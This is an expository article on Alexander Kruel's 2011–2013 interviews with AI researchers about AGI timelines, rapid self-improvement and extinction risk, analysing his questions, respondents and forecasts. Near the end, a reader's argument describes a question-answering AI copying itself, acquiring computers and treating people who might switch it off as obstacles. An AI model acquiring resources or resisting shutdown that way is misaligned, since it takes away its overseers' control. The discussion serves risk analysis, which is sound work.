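# Alexander Kruel's 2011–2012 interviews with researchers on AI timelines and risk

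## How Kruel chose his questions and his experts

In June 2011 Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing researchers a short list of questions about the risks of artificial intelligence. He asked how likely it was that a badly designed AI would wipe out humanity and how fast an AI might improve itself. He soon added a question about when machines would reach human-level intelligence. By 2013 he had published answers from about three dozen respondents, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, the neural-network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Nils Nilsson, who had worked in AI since the field's early years.

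LessWrong described itself as a community blog about human rationality. Many of its members followed the work of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit concerned with risk from advanced AI, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. SIAI wanted to work out how to build "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is safe for people and respects their values, and preferably to prove mathematically that an AI had these properties before anyone switched it on.

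Kruel said he was neither a programmer nor a computer scientist. His views fell somewhere between those of SIAI and its critics. In the comments on his post *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, he wrote that he had donated to SIAI a few times because he thought its concern deserved an organisation devoted to it. He still found SIAI's central argument speculative, and he sided with the inventors of the relevant theory when they disagreed with SIAI.

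Kruel opened his posts by saying that he was emailing experts to "raise and estimate" academic awareness of risks from AI. These aims conflict, because raising awareness means trying to change the attitudes being estimated. He told a critic that how the experts read a question was interesting, but "that they are introduced to the concept is the important part". Elsewhere he argued that researchers have students and colleagues, and that a researcher who had at least heard of the risk might think twice on noticing something dramatic in the laboratory.

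### The terms in the questions

In his first questions about dates, Kruel asked about "human-level" machine intelligence without defining the phrase. He later asked about AI roughly as good as humans, perhaps unevenly, at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the broad range of tasks people can, rather than one narrow task such as chess. Self-modification means an AI rewriting its own program, here to become far more capable. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

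Kruel defined "badly done AI" as an AGI "capable of self-modification that is not provably non-dangerous". This is broader than the ordinary sense of "badly done", because even a careful and competent team would produce badly done AI if its system could rewrite itself and nobody had proved it safe. He then asked for P(human extinction | badly done AI), the probability of human extinction given that someone builds such a system. A respondent who thought nobody would ever build one could still, in principle, give a high number.

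For dates, Kruel used a 10/50/90 question, which asks for the years by which the respondent thinks an event is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened. A full quantitative answer gives all three years. The spread between them shows how unsure the respondent is, which a single date would not.

### From one letter to a series

The series grew out of an email to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. On 10 June 2011 Kruel posted a draft under the title *Help writing Marvin Minsky* and asked the forum to improve both the email and its questions. The long draft cited a leading textbook on the possibility that success in AI might end the human race, described SIAI's mission and research, and closed with ten references. It also stated that Kruel had no tie to SIAI or to academia.

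Readers suggested heavy cuts to Kruel's draft message to Minsky. One asked why it included the passage on SIAI, which could only bias Minsky's estimates in one direction. Another thought the reading list was patronising to someone of Minsky's standing. Several wanted to drop an opening question on whether he agreed that risks from AI "have to be taken very seriously", because few people will tell a stranger that they don't take risks seriously. Kruel posted two revisions, each shorter than the last. The second left out both the SIAI passage and the references, but Minsky never replied.

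LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* reproduces the resulting template, which is brief. In it, Kruel says he is trying to learn how academics perceive AGI and its possible risks, and asks for answers and permission to publish them. He explains that he is not a journalist, represents no publication and has no formal academic ties, and that this is an informal interview for a community blog. He offers further reading only on request, and lists the people who have already answered.

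Kruel published an interview with Stan Franklin, who worked on computer models of the mind, on 11 June, the day after the request for help, and one with Schmidhuber on 15 June. Legg, Abram Demski, Richard Carrier and the reinforcement-learning researcher Michael Littman also had a post each. Kruel then published answers from groups of respondents in four numbered posts. The second appeared after 7 October 2011, since Nilsson refers in it to an essay of that date. The third appeared in January 2012, because one of its respondents links to a newspaper article of 8 January and the fourth post followed on 19 January.

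Kruel interviewed eight more people but did not cross-post those interviews to LessWrong. Gyrodiot's index of the posts, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (2020), dates the whole series from 2011 to 2013. The research project AI Impacts, in *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), thought it had "probably" ended in 2012. The later date looks right, because editors of the LessWrong wiki added the interviews with Matt Mahoney and the mathematician Timothy Gowers only after adding a link to a blog post by "MIRI", a name that did not exist before 2013.

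### First and revised questions

Kruel changed his questions several times. The largest change concerns whether he asked when human-level AI will arrive, which was not among the five questions that Schmidhuber answered in June 2011. The main versions compare as follows.

| Subject | June 2011 | First two group posts | Revised set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | No question | 10/50/90 question on "roughly human-level machine intelligence" | 10/50/90 question on AI about as good as people, or unevenly better, at programming, engineering, mathematics and science |
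| Self-modification | Chance that a human-level or lesser AI becomes massively superhuman within hours or days | The same for a human-level AGI, within hours, days or five years | The same time spans, for an AI with roughly professional competence at general reasoning |
| Extinction | Chance of "us being wiped out by badly done AI" | Chance of extinction given badly done AI, with the definition | Chance of extinction within 100 years, given a self-modifying AI without a proof of safety |
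| Precautions | Importance of making AI "provably friendly" before attempting AGI | The same, with a question about money | Importance of researching the risks before attempting to build such an AI |
| Comparisons | Awareness of the risk among AI researchers; AI against other existential risks | Both | Neither |
| Other | None | A milestone that would put human-level AI within five years | Difficulty of going beyond human level; whether AI will overwhelmingly outperform people at research |

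Kruel made most of the changes in response to particular complaints. Several experts objected to "human-level" as a measure, and a reader of the second group post proposed naming activities such as programming, engineering and research. Kruel first tried the forum's phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization competence" on William Uther, a machine-learning researcher, and then settled on the plain list of subjects. Another reader pointed out that "as good as humans" still seemed to require an AI that matched people at every skill. Kruel added "or better, perhaps unevenly", which made human performance a minimum that an AI with uneven abilities could meet. The 100-year limit came from a respondent, Kevin Korb, who observed that the probability of humans eventually going extinct is 1.

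The last term Kruel dropped was "provably friendly". Critics said that researchers would not know what it meant, and Kruel at first replied that he was interested in how they would interpret it. He later asked about research on risks instead. But he rejected a proposal to ask experts to suppose that a vastly superhuman AI would be possible in 100 years, and then to say how important its safety would be. He thought this would lead them to the desired answer, because the dispute was over whether the supposition was true.

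The revisions improved the questions but made the answers less uniform, so pooling the replies combines answers to different questions. In the fourth group post, Leo Pape and Donald Loveland answered the older questions. Eight other people answered the newer ones, but four of those eight replied to the old wording about provable friendliness.

### Who answered

Kruel acknowledged that he had no sampling plan. He wrote to people with many citations or a good reputation, people he found on Wikipedia or by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning", people who had written papers, and anyone forum members suggested. He also wrote to organisations, including the American defence research agency DARPA. A few people volunteered answers. Although Hugo de Garis and Ben Goertzel both worked on AGI, he ruled out de Garis at the start and saw no need to ask Goertzel, whose views he already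 knew. He published every answer he had permission to publish, and asked each respondent to check the published text for errors.

The largest group worked in mainstream AI or close to it. Nilsson, Pat Hayes and Hector Levesque were known for work on how machines represent knowledge and reason with it, Loveland for automated theorem proving, Michael Dyer for work on language, and Korb for work on reasoning with probabilities. A second group was trying to build general intelligence or describe it mathematically, and included Legg, Schmidhuber, Pei Wang, Laurent Orseau and Richard Loosemore. Peter Gács and John Tromp came from the theory of computation. Some respondents were not AI researchers. Gowers is a mathematician, Larry Wasserman a statistician and Carrier a historian. Of the 27 people whose date estimates were detailed enough for a dataset, AI Impacts classified 10 as AGI researchers,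 13 as other AI researchers, one as a futurist and three as none of these.

LessWrong lists 36 experts, while AI Impacts counts 37 without naming them. The extra person may be someone who answered outside the formal interviews, or the difference may be a miscount. One candidate is a commenter on the Schmidhuber interview whom Kruel recognised as someone he had been meaning to write to. Kruel asked him the questions in the comments and got a set of estimates, but the list has no separate entry for that exchange. Another candidate is a David Lucifer, whom a reader of the fourth post mentions in a way that suggests he had given dates too.

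### Who did not

Kruel reported in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* that most of the people he wrote to in the first days did not reply, and that a few answered but did not want their answers published. He paraphrased four of them without names. One thought the people at SIAI were intelligent and well-meaning but naive about the nature of human thought. Another found opinions on the subject stronger than the evidence allowed. The third feared that people would come to depend on AI and lose their own mental abilities. The fourth saw no present threat but took the future risk seriously.

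The first group post added eleven more anonymous replies. They sort roughly like this:

- Three people pleaded lack of expertise. One of them, a supporter of asking experts for probabilities, did not count himself well enough informed, though he might say more "in private in a bar".
- Two objected to the format. A short answer would mislead, and one of them would have had to write a small essay to say what he believed.
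- Two could not or would not speak publicly, one of them because of his employer's policy.
- Two rejected the forecasting itself. One expected a series of separate abilities and no single arrival of human-level AI. The other held that AI was stuck until someone comparable to Newton or Einstein came along.
- Two gave no real reason.

Kruel does not seem to have published how many people he contacted, so readers can't calculate a response rate. The refusals suggest that people who distrusted forecasts, or their own competence to make them, had more reason to decline, so the series probably makes researchers seem more willing to make numerical forecasts than they were.

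### The dispute over method

The sharpest criticism came from Paul Christiano, later a leading researcher on AI alignment, in a LessWrong comment on the second group post. He wrote that the question about rapid self-modification was unlikely to draw useful answers and likely to make Kruel look uninformed. He feared that such loaded questions would mainly make some researchers less receptive to serious arguments about AI risk. He advised Kruel to condense four of the questions and deliberate more between rounds.

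A commenter on the Schmidhuber interview had already warned against "souring people on the topic". For many researchers, an unsolicited email would be their first contact with the idea, and a short email from a stranger has little room for argument and little credibility. The commenter preferred to wait for an academic book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing on the subject.

Rude comments on the forum did not help. One reader called Hayes the most clueless of his group. A remark from an expert soon appeared in the comments: "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." Another reader complained of a "complete lack of charity" towards people who almost certainly knew more about machine learning than their critics.

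Some of the proposed remedies would have made the series a worse measure of expert opinion. At the suggestion of Steve Rayhawk, a forum member, Kruel began asking respondents whether they knew certain mathematical theories of ideal AI, such as AIXI, which defines a perfect learning agent that no real computer could run. Rayhawk wanted to see whether people who knew these theories held particular views on risk. He also meant the question as a "conceptual speed bump" against unthinking dismissal, and conceded that in a scientific survey one would have to test the effect of such a leading question. Others replied that even open-minded machine-learning researchers found AIXI silly. The question is not in the final set.

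Kruel said in his defense that SIAI knew what his emails looked like and that he turned to it for help when an expert's reply needed an answer. He also pointed out on *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, the discussion page of LessWrong's wiki article, that he had twice asked the forum to refine the questions and had changed them both times, though he did not accept every suggestion. He called the questions "both neutral and to the point".

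The successive drafts support Kruel against the charge of carelessness. The questions are harder to defend as neutral, at least in the early versions, since "badly done AI" and "provably friendly" both assume SIAI's view of the problem. Neither side had much evidence about whether the questions put people off. One professor told Kruel that the subject was important and that he would look into it, and Nilsson called the goals of LessWrong "extremely important". Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, found the discussion "a little silly", but he may well have thought so before Kruel emailed him.

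The quarrel continued in the edit history of LessWrong's wiki article *Interview series on risks from AI*. Someone changed the first sentence to call the series "unreflective" and "poorly thought-out", arguing that Kruel had taken no care to avoid questions that would invite disdain. Someone later removed those words and wrote that the community had had the chance to refine the questions before the interviews began.

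## When the experts expected human-level AI

The three years in an answer to Kruel's 10/50/90 question are points on a rising curve, because the chance that human-level AI has already been developed can't fall as time passes. Someone who answers 2030, 2050 and 2100 would be about as surprised to see it before 2030 as to be still waiting for it in 2100, since they give each a 10% chance. A researcher who sees a one-in-five chance that human-level AI will never exist can't give a 90% year, because their estimate never rises above 80%.

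The dates are also conditional. Kruel asked people to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, and an explanatory line added no wars, no disasters and "beneficially political and economic development". The dates should therefore be earlier than they would be without these assumptions. How much earlier is hard to say, because Kruel did not explain what "beneficially" meant. He might have meant the absence of a depression, or several decades of generous research budgets. Korb gave his years and then called the assumptions unrealistic: "There will be disruptions." Levesque gave no dates and remarked that plenty of factors besides war would matter.

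### The dates

According to AI Impacts, twenty people named all three years. Thirteen of their answers, in order of the middle date, are these ("revised" means the wording about science, mathematics, engineering and programming):

| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | Revised |
| Monica Anderson | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 | Revised |
| Abram Demski | 2017 | 2027 | 2062 | "Human-level" |
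| Shane Legg | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 | "Human-level" |
| J. Storrs Hall | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | Revised |
| Pei Wang | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 | Revised, read as AI that works on human principles |
| Eray Ozkural | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 | Revised |
| Laurent Orseau | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 | Revised |
| Nils Nilsson | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | AI able to do about 80% of human jobs |
| Brandon Rohrer | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 | "Human-level" |
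| Michael Littman | 2050 | 2062 | 2112 | "Human-level" |
| Tim Finin | 2031 | 2111 | 2211 | "Human-level"; he wrote 20, 100 and 200 years |
| Kevin Korb | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 | Revised |

No middle date falls between 2032 and 2050. The eight earlier dates all come from people who were building general AI, were theorising about it or, like Hall, had written a book about its arrival. The five later dates come mostly from people in mainstream AI. Few people devote a career to AGI if they expect it in 2150, so the gap may reflect who chooses this work as much as what they learn by doing it.

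Some respondents explained their dates. Demski put most of his probability between 2020 and 2030 because he expected computers powerful enough to simulate a human brain to become widely available then. He thought less power would be enough, but that the software might lag by five to ten years. Ozkural's 90% date was 2045 because he assumed the right program would exist by 2035 and allowed ten years to teach it. Orseau hoped for the core of an AGI by 2025, then allowed five to twenty years for further research, engineering and learning. Anderson thought language would come first. Her middle date for a program that truly understands language as well as a 14-year-old was 2018, eight years before her date for science and engineering.

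Some of the researchers held these numbers loosely. Rohrer called his "wild-ass guesses", and Demski had doubled and halved his estimates within the few minutes he spent thinking about them. In the comments on *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, a reader noticed that Littman had put 40% of his probability on the twelve years from 2050 to 2062. Littman replied that he was "mostly being cheeky". He had taken 2050, which the series included as his 10% date, from a graph about the logic problem 3-SAT. The obvious method for solving 3-SAT takes about 2ⁿ steps for a formula with n variables, and over the decades researchers had found methods that take cⁿ steps, for smaller and smaller values of c. Littman had once drawn a line through those values, and it dropped below 1 in 2050. If c fell below 1, the exponential growth would disappear, and a whole class of problems that seem hopelessly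 slow to solve would become tractable. Littman did not believe that such a graph could predict the future, but he thought it was fun.

Littman had also polled his colleagues on similar questions while teaching at Princeton in 2001. He concluded that you learn more from such a survey about the researchers' state of mind than about whether their predictions will come true.

### The quarrel over "human-level"

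Hayes refused to give dates because he did not accept that intelligence has levels. He argued that intelligence, unlike sea level, has too many sides to measure on a single scale. Machines had been superhuman in some ways for years, while in others they were subhuman, or rather non-human. If Kruel meant an accurate copy of a human personality, like the computer HAL in the film *2001*, Hayes expected it never to be built. He thought such a machine was probably close to impossible and certainly no use, since there are already plenty of people. He did expect self-driving cars, which are not artificial humans, to drive far better than people because their attention would not wander.

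Bentley called the phrase "largely meaningless". He argued that every living species has evolved for as long as humans have and copes well with its own problems, so in one sense all life has human-level intelligence. He added that an artificial brain could resemble a human one only if it went through a similar evolutionary history. One anonymous expert wrote that AI had already arrived by some measures but was far off by others.

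Uther found a different ambiguity. If a robot needs twenty years of upbringing to become as clever as a 20-year-old, it could count as human-level either when its makers switch it on or twenty years later. Demski noticed the same problem and advised adding twenty years to one of his other answers if Kruel meant a machine at the level of a child.

These objections are sound, but they don't make it impossible to give a date. A forecaster can set a minimum for each task on a list and estimate when a single system will meet them all, without ranking minds on one scale. Legg also called "human level" a rather vague term and expected machines to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, but he still gave three dates. Part of the trouble was what the phrase brought to mind. A LessWrong reader suggested that well-informed people hear it, think of the humanlike machines of science fiction,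 and criticise those. This fits Hayes well, since his "never" is about HAL, and it would be a mistake to record him as expecting capable AI very late.

### Two repairs

Nilsson agreed that human intelligence has many parts, and he replaced the question with one he could answer, based on the "employment test" he had proposed in an earlier essay as an alternative to the Turing test. A machine passes the Turing test if people who converse with it can't tell it from a person. The employment test measures how many human jobs a machine could do. The machine doesn't have to resemble a human, and it can do well on the test despite some gaps in its abilities. Nilsson gave Kruel the dates by which he expected AI to perform around 80% of those jobs at least as well as people.

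A reader of the second group post liked the idea at first, then began to doubt it. The reader wondered whether a job as rare as flossing horses' teeth should count as much as teaching. In an imaginary economy of 100 workers, where 82 drive and nine other occupations have two workers each, a machine that can only drive does 82% of the jobs if one counts workers but 10% if one counts occupations. The reader also noted that the mix of jobs changes as machines take them over. If all 82 drivers moved to new work that the machine can't do, its score by headcount would fall to zero, although it would drive as well as before. Fixing the list of jobs at some date and weighting it by the number of workers would solve both problems. Nilsson did neither in his reply, though "around 80%" suggests that he wanted only a rough threshold.

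Kruel's own solution was to ask about science, mathematics, engineering and programming instead of "human-level" AI. A reader of *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* thought the answers had improved a lot after the change, and Uther found automated science a much clearer thing to ask about. But the numbers are too small to show that the new wording made people more willing to give dates. In the four group posts, three of the ten people who answered the old wording gave full dates, compared with seven of the eleven who answered the new one. Six of those seven worked on AGI or had written about it. Of the other five people who answered the new wording, only Korb gave full dates, which is no better than the old rate.

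The researchers also interpreted Kruel's question about dates in different ways. Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean that the AI would process information on the same principles as people, regardless of what it could do. Cohen pointed out that programs were making modest scientific discoveries as early as the 1970s. If Kruel meant complete, autonomous scientists, Cohen saw little reason to think anyone wanted them, and he expected a few more decades of assistants and amplifiers. Anderson noted that Mathematica, a program that does advanced mathematics, solves problems only after a person has worked out which equations apply, and she wanted a machine that could do that step too. The date depends on how much of a scientist's job the machine must do alone. It also depends on which humans the machine has to equal, since an average person can't program at all. Kruel specified professional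 competence in his question about self-modification but not in the one about dates.

Dyer objected to the question's focus on technical work. He thought computers would find it easier than language, and that language is why people dominate the planet. He also refused to give percentages because a first breakthrough can come long before a cheap, common product. Decades passed, for example, between the first mobile phone and the billionth.

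The two revisions describe different events, and either could come first. Many jobs require manual work, so an AI could match people at mathematics and programming long before robots could do 80% of human work. But few people are scientists, so a machine could also pass Nilsson's test without being able to do any science. The gap between his 2050 and Hall's 2030 therefore doesn't simply reflect a disagreement about the speed of progress.

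### Legg's 2028

Legg has repeated his forecast for longer than anyone else in the series. His 10%, 50% and 90% dates are 7, 17 and 39 years from 2011. The second wait is about 2.4 times the first, and the third is about 2.3 times the second. One would expect such similar factors from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This distribution has a long tail on the late side, which is why his 90% date is 22 years after his 50% date and his 10% date is only ten years before it.

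On 31 December 2011, Legg wrote that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged. It was a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode (the most likely date) of 2025, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war happened. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic sight, hearing, movement and language that it had mostly learned.

The two versions of Legg's forecast do not quite match. The mean of a log-normal divided by its mode is e raised to the power 1.5σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Here that ratio is 17/14, so σ is about 0.36. The median then falls in about 2027, with 10% and 90% dates of about 2021 and 2036. Legg's interview answer corresponds to a much wider spread, with a σ of about 0.67. He called the forecast unchanged, but its 90% date had moved fourteen years earlier, so he was evidently more sure of 2028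 than of the uncertainty around it. He may have written "mean" when he was thinking of the median, but the 90% date would then be about 2041, still earlier than in the interview.

TIME reported in 2023 that Legg still held to the date. He said he had first arrived at it more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The forecast is therefore older than his doctorate and much older than DeepMind. He may have kept it because progress matched his expectations, or because he had grown attached to it.

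Legg gave the date again in December 2025. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, would follow three to six years later. Legg also proposed a test in which the system must pass all the typical tasks, and teams of people with full access to its workings must then search for months without finding a weak point.

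It is uncertain whether this is the event Legg dated in 2011, because neither he nor Kruel defined it then. His forecast has not moved if he meant an ordinary person's abilities, but it has slipped to between 2031 and 2034 if he meant everything that humans can do. TIME explained AGI as AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can, which could fit either meaning. Legg's later test is stricter in one respect, since it would treat a weakness at an ordinary task as a failure, whereas in 2011 he expected a human-level machine to be worse than people at some things.

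Forecasting a 50% chance by 2028 is also bolder in 2025 than it was in 2011. On the curve from Legg's interview, the chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2025 was nearly 40%. If that curve is updated only for the fact that it has not arrived yet, the chance of arrival by 2028 falls to about one in five. On the narrower curve from December 2011, it would be one in three. To stay at 50%, Legg must now expect faster progress over the remaining years or be forecasting an easier milestone.

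### The medians and the missing answers

AI Impacts used Luke Muehlhauser's spreadsheet to calculate the median date at each probability from the twenty full answers. The medians were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Any one expert may not have given all three dates, because each median can come from different people. The medians also combine dates for "human-level" AI with dates for the revised list of subjects and for Nilsson's 80% of jobs.

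A larger problem is that the medians leave out 17 of the 37 interviewees AI Impacts counted. The median for all 37 would be the nineteenth-earliest middle date. That would be the second-latest of the twenty dates given if the missing 17 would all have named later dates, and the second-earliest if they would all have named earlier ones. Among the thirteen answers in the table, the second-earliest middle date is 2026 and the second-latest is 2111, and the other seven answers can only widen that range. So the median for the whole group could be anywhere from 2026 to 2111, and perhaps beyond.

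Those are extreme cases, and what the missing people did write makes some outcomes likelier than others. Several of them gave a rough date but not three years:

- Loveland put full functional replacements for humans more than 100 years away at 50% and 200 years away at 90%. He gave no 10% date for them.
- Pape thought that human-level intelligence needed a body, and expected it to take at least several hundred years.
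- Tromp did not expect success in his lifetime, which he took to mean about 40 more years.
- Dyer remembered Kurzweil's forecast as some time before mid-century and thought it at least 50 years too early.
- Gács answered only for 90%, and said that at least 80 years would pass before jokes about the stupidity of machines went out of date.

The first four clearly did not expect human-level AI until after 2050. The thirteen full answers in the table have a median of 2030, and adding only these four moves the median to 2050. By requiring all three years, AI Impacts left out a group who mostly expected a long wait.

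The people who rejected the question are hard to include in a median, which depends only on the order of the answers. "Never" can count as the latest answer, but the reply that "human-level" means nothing is neither early nor late. Plaisted and Levesque had no objection to the phrase but didn't know the answer, though Plaisted observed that human-level AI always seems to come later than people expect. Leaving all of these people out amounts to assuming that they would have answered much like the others, which is a strange assumption about Hayes and Bentley because they had explained why they could not answer.

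## What the experts said about self-improvement and extinction

Kruel's extinction question was conditional on someone building badly done AI, that is, a self-modifying AGI that nobody has proved safe. The overall chance that such a machine wipes out humanity also depends on whether anyone builds it:

P(extinction by such an AI) = P(someone builds it) × P(extinction | someone builds it)

Suppose one researcher sees a 2% chance that anyone will build it this century and a 50% chance of extinction if they do. Another is certain that someone will build it and sees a 1% chance of extinction. Both see a 1% chance of extinction overall, but the first should answer Kruel's question with 50% and the second with 1%.

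Several respondents seem to have answered a different question from the one Kruel asked. Paul Cohen, who wanted to model how children's minds develop, wrote "From where I sit today, near zero", which seems to be a judgement about how far away such AI was. David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, expected people to be worried enough about misuse to take safeguards. That is a reason to doubt that anyone would build the machine carelessly, but little evidence about what would happen if they did. Nilsson's "0.01% probability during the current century" could be either a conditional or an overall estimate.

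The question in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* did not include the condition, and Schmidhuber replied, "Low for the next few months." Kruel asked Legg about "negative" and "extremely negative" consequences of badly done AI, with extinction as the negative outcome and human suffering as the extremely negative one, but did not define "badly done" for him.

Demski pointed out that even the full definition was too broad, because programs that could modify themselves and had no proof of safety already existed and had done little harm. He assumed that Kruel meant such a system at roughly human level.

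### How likely they thought extinction was

These ten respondents answered both the extinction question and the self-improvement question. Where the last column has three figures, they are the probabilities that a human-level AI would become massively superhuman within hours, within days and within five years.

| Respondent | Extinction | Rapid self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | Zero | Zero |
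| Peter Bentley | Less likely than a takeover by "your pot plant" | "It won't happen" |
| Nils Nilsson | 0.01% this century | 5%, 50%, 90% |
| Tim Finin | 0.1% (he wrote 0.001) | 0.01%, 0.01%, 1% |
| Abram Demski | 0.1% | Near zero; 1%, 5%, 90% if the AI gains computing power |
| Brandon Rohrer | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Paul Cohen | "near zero" | Days, weeks or months, once a machine understands what it reads |
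| Hector Levesque | "Low" | "Good" |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | "Low for the next few months" | "High for the next few decades" |
| Shane Legg | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Possibly very fast, possibly impossible |

Hayes called the idea of extinction by AI ludicrous. His estimate of zero is a much stronger claim than Finin's 0.1%, because no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. He probably meant it to express contempt for the question. Bentley thought that clever AI posed no danger, and that the only AI likely to kill people was a stupid one they had relied on too much. He also wrote that he agreed with Hayes, whose answers Kruel had already published. Rohrer had also been reading earlier replies, so the answers were not fully independent.

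Demski was unusual in showing his working. He described a human-level AI that would very probably cause extinction if five things were true of it, and gave each a rough probability:

- it has long-term goals of its own (0.1)
- nobody has socialised it (0.1)
- it finds spare computing power on the internet (0.9)
- its goals are very bad for humans (0.5)
- it has no equally capable peers (0.1)

The product is 0.00045, which Demski rounded up to 0.001 to allow for other routes to extinction. His first version mistakenly included an extra factor of 0.1, and his estimate rose tenfold after a reader pointed this out. The result is very sensitive to his guesses. If the three conditions he put at 0.1 were each at 0.3, the product would be about 0.012. Demski himself saw a deeper problem in multiplying together a list of things that might reduce the risk, because every item added to the list makes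 the answer smaller. He wondered whether he had found so many of these factors because he had been looking for them.

Legg thought humans would probably go extinct eventually, but he distinguished extinction within a million years from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. He put the chance of the latter at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He considered prolonged suffering quite unlikely, because he thought a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently.

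Dyer was the most pessimistic. He gave a 100% chance that humans would lose their dominance, and thought they would escape extinction only if "our robot masters decide to keep some of us around". A reader of Legg's interview thought machines would keep some humans, reasoning that an intelligent machine would value history and might study humans to learn what alien species could be like. Humans would then avoid literal extinction, but the reader expected them to become a tiny fraction of the world's minds.

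AI Impacts concluded that most respondents seemed to find extinction from human-level AI implausible. It illustrated this with eleven replies, a selection it called arbitrary. The selection left out all four people in Nilsson's group post and everyone who had an interview to himself, including Legg. Nine of these eleven respondents treated extinction as unlikely, including Gács, who said "near 1%", and Korb, who saw every prospect of building an AI that behaves reasonably towards people. The other two were Dyer and Pei Wang. Wang refused to give a probability but agreed that AI could lead to extinction, as he thought any major scientific result could.

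Adding Nilsson, Bentley, Plaisted, Levesque, Demski, Legg and Schmidhuber brings the total to eighteen replies, of which fourteen treat extinction as unlikely. This supports the summary, but eighteen is only about half of the 37 interviewees, and a majority would be nineteen. "Implausible" also covers very different opinions. With seven billion people alive in 2011, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected 70 million deaths, and even Nilsson's 0.01% means 700,000. Someone could give either estimate and still consistently want a good deal of work on prevention.

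### How fast a machine might improve itself

The extinction scenario that worried SIAI began with an AI rapidly making itself superhuman. Nilsson, Levesque and Cohen all thought rapid improvement likely once a machine had reached human level, but all three gave extinction a low probability. Levesque may have meant something milder than Kruel did, since he said only that such a machine should learn what humans know more quickly.

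Hayes rejected the first step because nobody had demonstrated useful self-modification. He argued that a program is still the same program after it learns something, just as a person who learns becomes better informed but not more intelligent. This fairly describes most machine learning at the time, but not a program that rewrites its own method of learning, which is what Kruel was asking about. The lack of a demonstration is a reason for a low probability rather than zero.

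Others doubted that human-level ability would be enough. One anonymous expert pointed out that many human-level humans had worked on AI for a long time without producing a human-level AI. William Uther joked that he had had an internet connection for years and was not superhuman yet. He also asked why a laboratory of 50 researchers, which is surely smarter than one person, had not designed a smarter laboratory, and so on until laboratories had runaway intelligence. He suggested that people might already be close to the best possible problem solvers for the resources they use.

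In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, J. Storrs Hall argued that an AI, unlike a human researcher, can be duplicated, so its owners could make 20,000 copies and organise them like Google or Apple. How soon they could afford this would depend on the price of computing. He thought all the world's computers in 1970 might barely have been able to run one human-equivalent program, which would have had no chance of improving itself to a superhuman level. He expected that step to be trivial by 2050. But he also thought that much of science was limited by experiments and data, and that extra intelligence would not remove that bottleneck.

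Computing power made an even larger difference to Demski's answer. He thought an AI would have almost no chance of becoming massively superhuman within five years on its original hardware, but a 90% chance if it gained more hardware. Yet his extinction estimate included a 90% probability that the AI would find spare computing power. If that holds for human-level AI in general, his five-year figure should be about 81%. If it holds only for AIs with goals of their own, which he put at one in ten, the figure should still be about 8%, well above "very near zero".

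In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman gave a probability of 1% for five years, since that at least left time for some experiments. Legg thought that the people who understood a human-level AI would probably scale it up to something significantly superhuman, and that the machine would start improving itself only after that. "We just don't know", he said, how fast this later stage would go. It might be very fast, or even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from each addition of computing power.

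Schmidhuber was more confident because he thought some of his own work was "almost there". He had designed the Gödel machine, a program that searches for proofs about itself. It can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches, once it has proved that the change would help it achieve the goal its designers set, even after accounting for the computing time used. He proposed starting it with a method by Marcus Hutter, who had worked with Legg on the theory of ideal AI. Hutter's method solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the fastest program that provably solves it, apart from a delay that does not grow with the size of the input.

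The difficulty is the fixed delay, which becomes negligible for large enough inputs but can be longer than the age of the universe. No computer could ever search one by one through all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of a million bits, for example. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the slowdown mattered for many real problems, though he hoped that practical versions might come soon. His proof showed that a machine could improve itself optimally, but left open whether anyone could build one that did so in a useful amount of time.

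### Hayes's harmless scholar

Hayes argued against danger by describing a machine that only answers questions. He compared it to an "unworldly boffin" who wants to be left alone to think and has no wish to change the world. He saw no reason for such a machine to feel friendly or unfriendly toward people, or to want power unless someone designed it to.

A LessWrong reader replied that Hayes had described exactly what worried SIAI, which used "unfriendly" for an AI that doesn't care about humans. Like a scholar, a machine that cares only about answering a question would do research if it didn't know the answer. It would do this as effectively as it could, and for a hard question it would start by making more copies of itself. More computers would give it a better chance of answering correctly, so people who need those computers, or might switch them off, would be obstacles.

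Whether this follows depends on how the machine works. A program could run a fixed calculation on the computers it has, print its best answer and stop. Nothing in that calculation would lead it to seize a data centre. Another program could compare all the actions open to it and choose those most likely to lead to a correct answer, which might include acquiring more computers. Both programs answer questions and neither has any feelings about people, but Hayes was thinking of the first and his critic of the second.

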